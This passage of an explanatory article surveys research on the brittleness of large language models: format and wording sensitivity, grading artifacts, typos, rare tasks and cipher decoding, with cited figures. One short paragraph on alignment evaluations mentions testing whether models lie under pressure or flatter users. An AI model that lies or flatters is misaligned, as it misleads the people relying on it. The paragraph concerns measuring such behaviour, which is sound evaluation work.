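# Brittleness of large language models under changes to prompts and problems

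## What brittleness is and what it could show about competence

Large language models sometimes lose accuracy or change their answers after a change to a question that should not affect a competent solver. Researchers call this brittleness. The best-known reports of it date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that developers have long since replaced. In these reports, accuracy shifted with the layout of a question, how probable the right answer was as a piece of text, the direction in which a question asked for a fact, and the names and numbers in school maths problems. People often infer from these reports that the models' competence is shallow.

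### How a model comes to answer a question

Developers build a language model in stages, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe in textbook form. During pretraining the model receives a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and learns to predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters Θ, so as to raise the sum

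$$\sum_{i} \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the prediction draws on. Nothing in this sum rewards a correct answer as such. It goes up when the model gives high probability to whatever people in fact wrote next, and correct arithmetic is only one of many regularities that help.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's preferences between responses. For maths and code, where a program can check the answer, they add reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Most reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are trained this way.

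A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples before the question. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually scored by accuracy, the share the model gets right. If the questions were in the model's training text, a high score may reflect memorization, a problem researchers call contamination.

### One sum and four changes to it

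In an invented school arithmetic problem, Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? The solver multiplies 4 by 6, subtracts 5 and gets 19.

| Change | Altered sum | What a competent solver does |
|---|---|---|
| New layout or wording | "Q:" replaces "Question:", or Maya "purchases four packs of six" | Answers 19 again |
| New names and numbers | Tomas buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 9 | Uses the same method and gets 47 |
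| An added irrelevant fact | Three of the pencils are red | Ignores the colour and answers 19 |
| The reverse direction | Maya has 19 pencils left after giving away 5; they came in 4 equal boxes; how many did each box hold? | Undoes the steps: 19 + 5 = 24, and 24 ÷ 4 = 6 |

A new layout or wording is a meaning-preserving change, one that leaves the question and its correct answer the same. In practice, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the change not alter the expected answer or remove information that the solver needs. New numbers can change the difficulty, since 7 × 8 is harder for most children than 4 × 6, so a fair comparison has to keep the difficulty the same. The reversed sum is strictly speaking a different problem, but it belongs here because someone who understands how the quantities are related can work in either direction.

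Each change exposes a different kind of bad solver. One that had memorised "19" would fail as soon as the numbers changed. Another might have learned a rule of thumb, such as multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting any that follow. That rule still works with new names, new numbers and most rewordings, but it wrongly gives 16 when the problem adds that three of the pencils are red, and 91 when the problem is reversed.

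This kind of success is shallow competence. It rests on surface features that correlated with right answers in training, rather than on a procedure that works for the whole class of problems. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a blatant case, in which a system that identified malignant skin cancers relied partly on the presence of a ruler in the photograph.

### The argument from brittleness

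The inference to shallow competence runs as follows.

1. Changes of these kinds do not affect a competent solver.
2. They do affect language models.
3. So the models' success rests on surface patterns.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of reasoning the robustness strategy. They compare it to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor begins to suspect cheating or recycled questions.

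The two premises show at most that the models are not competent. The third line adds that surface patterns explain their success. This is an inference to the best explanation, and it holds only if no rival explanation does as well. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude more cautiously that we should be less confident that the model has the capacity. The student's marks also fell to chance, a far bigger drop than recent models show under rewording. When Romanou and colleagues took the most damaging change of each type on six multiple-choice benchmarks, the average loss was about 2.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 per cent for GPT-5, both models from 2025.

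### Competence that does not show

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity to do a task, from performance, which is how that capacity shows in behaviour on a given occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics of the 1960s. For example, native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", but this doesn't mean they never learned the past tense.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models without requiring a machine to know anything. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Premise 1 is therefore false as stated, because a competent solver may fail when conditions are far from ideal. They call the mistake of treating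 every failure as missing competence "auxiliary oversight", and they describe several ways it can happen.

Sometimes a test requires a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models puzzles that show one string of letters changing into another and ask the solver to change a new string in the same way. Accuracy dropped when they shuffled the alphabet, and they took this as a sign that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf concede that people also have to keep track of positions, but people can look back at the printed alphabet.

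Too little computation can have a similar effect. A model that must answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of processing. Each token of written working adds more, so a model can fail a problem with short working that it would solve with longer working. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to get the figure above, and they describe the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

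Interference also occurs inside the network. In small models trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), Nanda and colleagues found that a general procedure had already formed while memorised answers were still lowering the score on new sums. The memorised answers disappeared only later in training.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, directly measured a gap between competence and performance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can check, without asking the model, whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model in a prompt which word is most likely to come next. If the model handled the prompt perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

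Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing what a language model knows: reading the probabilities it assigns to words, and asking it a question in a prompt. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 family on word prediction, plausibility (whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview) and grammar. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the better score. The two methods agreed less as the task and its prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to this kind of prompt cannot settle whether the model lacks the grammatical rule.

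These are old models, none of them a chat model, and the prompts contained no solved examples. The probabilities are also an imperfect measure of competence, because picking the better of two sentences is easier than judging one alone, and a sentence may be probable merely because it resembles a lot of other text. But even a modest reading of the experiment casts doubt on premise 1, since the same model did better or worse on the same grammar depending on how the researchers tested it.

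Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to these systems. Hu and Levy quote the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". They take Katzir to mean that a network computes the same probabilities from the same text every time, so more time doesn't help it as it would help a person who has stumbled over a sentence. That part of the argument is now weaker, because reasoning models do a good deal better when they have time to produce longer working.

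### People are not perfectly stable either

Read strictly, premise 1 describes an ideal. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) says that a perfect model of the world would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings. People do not behave this way. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the instability of models to decades of survey research in which equivalent wordings drew different distributions of answers. The comparison is loose, because opinion questions, unlike sums, have no right answer.

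The Moses illusion, which Grzankowski and colleagues discuss, is a better match. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of what Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human competence.

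Getting the pencil sum wrong whenever some of the pencils are red still counts against a solver's competence. But premise 1 has to be weakened to the claim that such changes rarely affect a competent solver, and only slightly when they do. Because the weaker premise is about degree, it matters a great deal how large the effect on models is and whether anyone has measured it properly.

### Scoring and chance

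A lower score doesn't necessarily mean lower ability. A grading program that looks for "19" may mark "nineteen pencils" wrong. Many models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs. A small set of questions also leaves a wide margin of error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats sensitivity to surface changes as a failure of parallel-forms reliability, the requirement in psychology that two versions of a test give the same result. On that view, a drop in score is a reason to question the test before questioning the model's ability.

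Romanou and colleagues try to isolate the part of the variation that belongs to the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}_D$ captures variance from some questions being consistently easier for the model than others, and the term $\mathbb{E}_D$ captures variance from answers to the same question switching between right and wrong as the wording changes. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two sources of variance. For example, two models could both score 50 per cent on a two-question test. If one model always gets the first question right and the second wrong, whatever the wording, all its variance comes from difficulty. If the other model gets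 each question right under half the wordings, all its variance comes from brittleness.

Romanou and colleagues point out that they ran each version of each prompt only once, so they counted answers that flipped by chance as answers that flipped because of the wording. Their estimate that changes of wording and layout account for up to half of a model's variance is therefore an upper bound.

### From some failures to shallow competence

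Even if the effect is real and larger than any competent person would show, the conclusion treats competence as all or nothing. The clock-arithmetic networks contained both a general procedure and memorised answers, so "shallow" describes them only in part. A model may also be competent in some respects and not others. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on seven families of change at increasing severity. The stronger models coped well with surface changes that preserved meaning, but all four were fragile when instructions conflicted or a question rested on an impossible premise. The severity at which performance collapsed depended on the family of change.

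A result for one model may not hold for another, either. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models as agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unaltered tasks of one benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much when the conditions changed. With only 25 unaltered tasks, the equal scores are a rough match. Even so, a claim about language models in general needs evidence from more than a few models.

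Grzankowski and colleagues raise the specificity problem, which is the question of what exactly the model is supposed to be competent at. Failure on the reversed sum counts heavily against a capacity for "reasoning about quantities" but is no evidence against a capacity for "solving sums as textbooks set them". Critics and defenders can agree on every score and still disagree about competence because they define it differently.

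### Telling the two readings apart

Defenders of the models also face a problem if they accept any cause as an excuse for failure. Every failure has some cause, so the claim that a model is competent would be untestable.

Millière and Rathkopf's account gives a partial answer. It counts a demand as auxiliary only if the demand lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity under test. Reading the label "Q:" is not part of arithmetic, so trouble with it is auxiliary and can excuse a model's bad result. That excuse doesn't cover trouble with the red pencils, because working out which quantities matter is a large part of solving a word problem.

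When an obstacle might excuse a failure, researchers can test the excuse by removing the obstacle. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives two examples from psychology. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. They showed that they expect objects to fall once the task no longer required motor control. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language, but Nim still did not master its syntax.

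Language models have produced results like the infants'. In an earlier comparison, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions and training and the models had received neither. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. An equivalent test of brittleness would repeat the altered question with longer working, solved examples or a calculator, after researchers had predicted which of these should help. Wrong answers are also informative, since a run of 16s on the pencil sum would suggest that the model was using the rule of thumb, whereas scattered errors would not. The altered questions must also differ from those the model has seen by more than a change of names, though Grzankowski and colleagues admit that nobody has a good account of how much novelty is enough.

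More direct evidence comes from inside the network. van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: behavioural evidence from test answers, representational evidence about what information a model's internal activity contains, and mechanistic evidence about whether the model uses that information. Their clearest example is a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited version. To get a comparable result for word problems, researchers would need to locate the quantities and steps in a model's internal activity, alter one, and see the answer change accordingly. This work requires access to a model's parameters, so researchers have done most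 of it on small models and narrow tasks.

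## Changing the format or wording of a question

Layout is a good first test of brittleness because a colon or a capital letter should not affect the answer to a question. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurement of this effect, on models that are now several generations old.

### Generating equivalent formats

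To vary the layout without touching the meaning, they wrote a small grammar for prompts. Its basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for text:

$$B_1(d,s,f) = f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle$$

Here $d$ is the descriptor, $s$ the separator, and $f$ a function that sets the casing, for instance by turning "Passage" into "PASSAGE". A second rule joins several fields, with the same spacing $c$ between them:

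$$B_2(X_1,\dots,X_n,c) = X_1\,c\,X_2\,c\,\cdots\,c\,X_n$$

A third rule varies the labels in lists of options (A, 1 or a Roman numeral) and the brackets or full stops around them. The pencil sum could appear as "Question: … Answer: …" on two lines, or as "QUESTION - …, ANSWER - …" on one.

Two formats count as equivalent if they use the same rules and the same descriptors. Shortening "Question" to "Q" changes the descriptor, so the new format isn't equivalent, although few people would say that it alters the question. Sclar and colleagues also ruled out unnatural combinations of line breaks and matched the instructions to the labels, so that a prompt with options I and II never asks for "A or B". Each prompt contained an instruction, one or more solved examples and the new question. The examples and their order stayed the same across formats.

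The spread is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. For formats $p_1,\dots,p_n$, a set of questions $\mathcal{D}$ and accuracy $m$,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i,\mathcal{D}) - \min_i m(p_i,\mathcal{D})$$

Computing this in full for a single task with 320 formats and 1,000 questions would require a model to answer 320,000 prompts. FormatSpread, the search program built on the grammar, used 40,000. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for finding which of many slot machines pays best. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. In each round it draws one random value from every distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, tries that format on a small batch of new questions and updates its distribution. Promising formats therefore soon get more trials than poor ones. The program uses half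 of the prompts to find the best format and the other half to find the worst, by picking the lowest draw instead.

### How far accuracy moved

Sclar and colleagues tested how prompt format affects accuracy on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The gap persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, while LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6.

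Testing more formats can only increase the spread. Going from ten formats to twenty would raise it by at least five points on about 17 per cent of tasks, so a spread is hard to interpret without the number of formats tested. GPT-3.5's spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats is a much better result than a spread of 7.5 points over ten.

The effect on comparisons between models is arguably more serious. When one model beat another by at least two points under one format, switching to a different format made the other model win by at least two points about 14 per cent of the time. This held for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B, and for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. In 76 per cent of the reversals between the first pair, the difference was statistically significant under both formats.

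Researchers can't fix this by agreeing on a good format, because no format seems to be consistently better across models. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Sclar and colleagues advise reporting the range of results over several plausible formats when comparing models. Someone building a product around one prompt can reasonably test that prompt alone.

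### Whether the scoring is to blame

A model's score also depends on how its answers are graded. The figures for the LLaMA models come from probability ranking, which counts an answer as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact matching, which requires the model's output to begin with the correct answer. Exact matching raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, partly because the models often gave no valid option under some formats.

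One of their examples shows how much the scoring method matters. The task was to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 per cent under probability ranking, but lowered it from 61 to 33 per cent under exact matching. It is hard to attribute either gap to how well the model understood stereotypes. An accuracy of 4 per cent on a four-way choice is also far worse than guessing, which suggests that the layout was pushing the model towards particular wrong labels.

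Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains most of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, presenting each question in 12 templates. For multiple-choice questions, the templates varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. They then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a second language model, which was given the question and the correct answer and judged whether the response matched.

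On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, but the model presumably still knew the science, since it scored 90 per cent under another template. One template asked for an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". An answer in that form starts with "I", so the probabilities of the bare options at that point may be a poor guide to which one the model would have picked.

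Crude scoring causes this problem, and careful rules can avoid it without a judge. On the MATH benchmark, the conventional grader used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Anyone publishing a score should therefore explain how the grader extracted the answers and what it did with those it could not parse.

Better scoring seems to remove most of the very large drops, but it may leave many of the ordinary ones. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a close relative of the models in the 2023 study, and its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 under the judge. With twelve templates, the gap between best and worst is usually about three times the standard deviation, so 1.8 points implies a gap of roughly 6. That is fairly close to the median spread of 7.5 in the 2023 study, although the tasks and formats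 were different.

Model rankings also still varied with the template when the judge did the scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average correlation between the rankings under different templates was 0.15 for four models with conventional scoring, and the judge raised it to only 0.50 for the same four. The headline figure of 0.90 with the judge covers seven models, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.15.

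### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 3,600 answers by hand, covering 300 questions under all 12 templates. The students' marks agreed closely with the judge's. Only 73 per cent of the questions got the same mark from the students, right or wrong, under every template, an inconsistency that average accuracy does not show. The figure was 86 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

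The paper presents these numbers as evidence of stability, and they partly are, because a question counts as inconsistent if just one of the twelve templates gives a different result. Each benchmark contributed only 50 questions, so the 52 per cent is 26 questions and has a wide margin of error. The GPQA Diamond answers came from Gemma-2, a small model for such hard questions, and a model that is guessing will change its answer for almost any reason. Still, the mark changed at least once on more than a quarter of the questions, even though no tokens were sampled at random.

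An invented case shows how this can happen while accuracy stands still. A model answers 100 questions under two formats and scores 80 each time:

| | Right under format B | Wrong under format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under format A** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong under format A** | 10 | 10 |

Ten of the 100 questions go from right to wrong and ten go the other way, so the spread is 0. The item-level consistency, the share of questions marked the same way under every version, is 80 per cent. Reporting both numbers is useful because accuracy is enough for a company that wants to know how many customer queries the model will get right, but the 20 questions that flipped matter more to a patient who asks one medical question.

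The same invented case helps explain the share of variance that Romanou and colleagues attribute to the prompt in Brittlebench. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each of the 20 flipping questions has a variance of 0.25 and the others have none, so the prompt contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31 per cent of the total, even though the average did not change. In Brittlebench the prompt's share was about half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds and are compatible with quite small losses of accuracy.

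### Typos, padding and paraphrases in newer models

The losses in Brittlebench tend to be small for the strongest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell by about 2 per cent when the prompts contained typos. Across all six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos lowered its score by 4.3 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. The typos were frequent, as each word had a 50 per cent chance of receiving one. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check 2,400 questions with altered words, and it found only five in which the change had damaged information needed for the answer.

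The largest drops are harder to interpret. The March 2026 version of the paper put the maximum drop at about 12 per cent, and the revised version puts it at about 21. The higher figure matches the result for Llama 3.1-8B, which fell from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent when the researchers put five quotation marks at each end of the text. With solved examples in the prompt, the same padding lowered the model's score to 10.7 per cent, well below what guessing would give. The revised tests count an answer only if it appears inside a specified tag, so the model probably left out the tag in many cases. This failure to follow instructions matters to anyone whose software reads the tag, but it is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

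Changing the words in programming prompts, such as by splitting them with stray spaces, lowered Qwen-32B's score from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programs. The model copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs failed to run, though their logic was often intact.

Paraphrasing had mixed effects. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had two small models each reword ARC questions for the other to answer, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Automatic checks covered the paraphrases' length and whether they differed from the original, but not their meaning, and Navarro Carranza found by checking manually that some had added or lost information. In Brittlebench, where human raters scored nearly all the paraphrases as good or excellent, Claude Opus 4.5's score changed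 by less than half a point, while GPT-5's fell by about 5 points. A study therefore has to show that its paraphrases preserve the original meaning before it can attribute a drop in accuracy to the model.

Rankings remained sensitive too. A single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases, although this figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores. A leaderboard that uses only one wording is not precise enough to separate models by a point or less.

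### Whether reasoning helps

Writing out its reasoning gives a model the chance to restate a garbled question before answering. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, this made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly less sensitive to typos, missing function words and extra spaces in prompts. These flaws lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 89.2 per cent without written reasoning and from 93.0 to 90.6 per cent with it. The drop shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38, a statistically detectable difference. The number of errors rose by about a third in both conditions.

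Evidence from robotics is less encouraging. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied models that watch a recording of a robot and rate its progress towards a goal from 1 to 5. They kept the recording fixed and reworded the goal, for instance from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording turned an action into a goal state or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) to 61 per cent of recordings, GPT-5.1 to 30 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16 per cent. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the contradictions.

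A much smaller model trained to rate robots contradicted itself on only 9 per cent. It was also far more accurate, whereas most of the general models were off by about a full point on average. The general models may have been unstable partly because their ratings were uncertain to begin with. Rating robots differs greatly from answering exam questions, but it is relevant to using language models as graders. The grading model in the study by Hua and colleagues had an easier task, because it could compare each response with the correct answer. Where a grader has no answer key, researchers should reword the grading instructions as well as the questions. They should also state how much reasoning each model was allowed.

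### Training the sensitivity away

Developers can also train a model on many phrasings of the same task. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) compares several ways of doing this on four models. Sadrieh first finds that a template is rarely the best or the worst for all questions, so choosing a better template helps with some questions and hurts with others. The interaction between template and question accounted for 54 per cent of the variability in results on individual questions.

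Simply mixing phrasings into the training data makes their effects partly cancel out. In each training step, every phrasing produces a small adjustment to each of the model's parameters. For 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total size. Sadrieh instead combined the adjustments by adapting methods that other researchers use to merge separately trained models. In simplified form, if three phrasings produce +3, +2 and −1, the plain average is about 1.3. The merging method keeps only the adjustments with the majority sign, +3 and +2, and averages them to get 2.5.

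This nearly halved the variance on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy, when training adjusted all of a model's parameters. The other methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variance. A higher average after such training therefore does not by itself show that a model is less brittle.

### Alignment evaluations

Changes of wording can also affect the results of alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves, such as whether it lies under pressure or flatters the user. These evaluations are harder to check than exam questions because there is often no single right answer, a language model usually does the scoring, and some changes of wording are not clearly neutral. For example, presenting a request as hypothetical may give a model a legitimate reason to respond differently.

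Many of these evaluations also use few scenarios, and a model may respond differently to the same prompt if it is run twice. To detect an effect of wording, researchers need to run the original prompt many times, measure how much the score varies, and check whether scores vary more across reworded prompts. Without that comparison, a reported difference in honesty between two models could come from the phrasing of a few prompts.

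## How training text affects accuracy through frequency and order

Typos and odd labels make a prompt harder to read, but models have also failed on clear prompts because the right answer was an unusual sentence, because the task was a rare variant of a common one, or because the question reversed the order in which the training text gave a fact.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted the failures that come from rarity by considering what developers train language models to do. Their reasoning resembles a biologist's explanation of back pain: the human spine goes back to animals that walked on four legs, and it still shows. A system trained to predict the next word of internet text should likewise show traces of that training when people use it for something else. They made three predictions about tasks that a simple fixed procedure can solve:

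- **Task probability:** models do better on tasks that are common in training text than on rare ones of equal complexity.
- **Output probability:** models do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text.
- **Input probability:** models sometimes do better when the text they have to work on is probable, but this effect is weaker.

### Why a common wrong answer can win

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13 (rot-13), "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers. To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back 13 places, which works equally well whether the message is sensible or gibberish.

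A language model instead has to find the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the most probable output is the one with the highest $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$. The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message. The second, the prior, measures how common the sentence is regardless of the message. In a cipher, the likelihood should be 1 for the right sentence and 0 for all others, which would make the prior irrelevant. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so it gives some wrong sentences a small nonzero likelihood.

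Suppose the likelihood is 0.99 for the right sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one that is 1,000 times more common. The odds in favour of the wrong sentence are

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.99 \times 1} \approx 10$$

The wrong sentence is about 10 times as probable as the right one, even though the likelihoods strongly favour the right one. If the wrong sentence's likelihood fell to 0.0001, the right sentence would be about 10 times as probable as the wrong one. Better decoding can therefore hide the effect of the prior without changing the prior.

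McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's behaviour should look as if it computed these two factors, not that it does compute them. They expect rare tasks and rare inputs to cause errors by making the likelihood noisier, since the model has been trained less on them.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimated a prior of this kind over the shifts themselves. They gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters fit every shift equally well, so any preference has to come from the model. All three models favoured some shifts over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one shift, possibly because Julius Caesar famously used a shift of 3.

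### GPT-4's results

The predictions held for GPT-4, often by a wide margin:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

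The probable sentences came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers made improbable ones by swapping in unlikely words and then shuffling the word order, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each condition had 100 sentences, so a gap of 38 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Output probability had a detectable effect in almost every combination of model and task. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it got nothing right under any condition.

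The wrong answers are perhaps better evidence for the Bayesian account than the scores are. GPT-4 decoded a message that names "were chanted for security reasons" as "were changed for security reasons". On sentences like this, with one unexpected word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more common sentence more often than the right one. GPT-4 also decoded an unrelated message, encoded with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be". The Bayesian account predicts such errors when the likelihood carries almost no information and the prior determines the answer.

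Task frequency had a stronger effect. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text, but scored below 3 per cent on each of the other 22 shifts. Counting back 12 letters takes the same method as counting back 13, so GPT-4 had probably learned those three ciphers separately rather than a method that works for any shift. Claude 3 also did best at 13, but it decoded some rare shifts well, so its method seems to have been more general.

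The effect of output probability is weaker evidence of shallow competence, because a solver with a sound but error-prone procedure would also favour common sentences, much as people reading bad handwriting guess the more likely word.

The trouble with ciphers probably doesn't arise because tokens often span several letters. GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 words correctly in a separate test, so it had access to the letters. Input probability had little effect on most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out if they weren't in its training text.

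McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for language models, and explicitly do not claim that they are impossible. They therefore mostly used simple prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step on shift ciphers, its accuracy rose substantially, but it was still more accurate on the common cases. They did not test people, but they note that people also do better on tasks they have practised, though they expect the effect to be smaller in people.

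### Reasoning models on rare tasks

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on the preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared with o1. For example, it scored 100 per cent when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when it used the second letters. Scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shift ciphers of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with 13 when it wasn't. It also used far more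 hidden reasoning tokens on the rarer shift of 12, even where accuracy was almost the same. These results suggest that o1 had much better procedures than GPT-4 but was still biased towards common text.

Later reasoning models do very well on rare shifts, at least with easy words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 shifts with 25 seven-letter words each. With a short prompt that asked for step-by-step working, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44 per cent of the words, GPT-4o 80 per cent, and o3-mini between 94 and 98 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. At its best, o3-mini made ten errors in 625 words, so even if all ten fell on the 22 rarer shifts, it decoded 98 per cent of those words.

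This result is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 3 per cent, because single words are easier than whole sentences. The test also used only words that are very probable as text, so it doesn't show whether improbable answers still reduce accuracy. Format also affected the score here. When the prompt asked o3-mini to choose a strategy first, its score at the highest reasoning setting fell to 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to wrongly formatted answers.

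Reasoning training also seems to help with other unusual ciphers, such as Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and is rarer in training text than Caesar's cipher. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better on Atbash than GPT-4o. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did better still. A model that can run code can avoid the problem, since a few lines of Python will decode any shift cipher.

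### The reversal curse

Training text also presents each fact in a certain order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on "A is B" can answer with A when asked about B.

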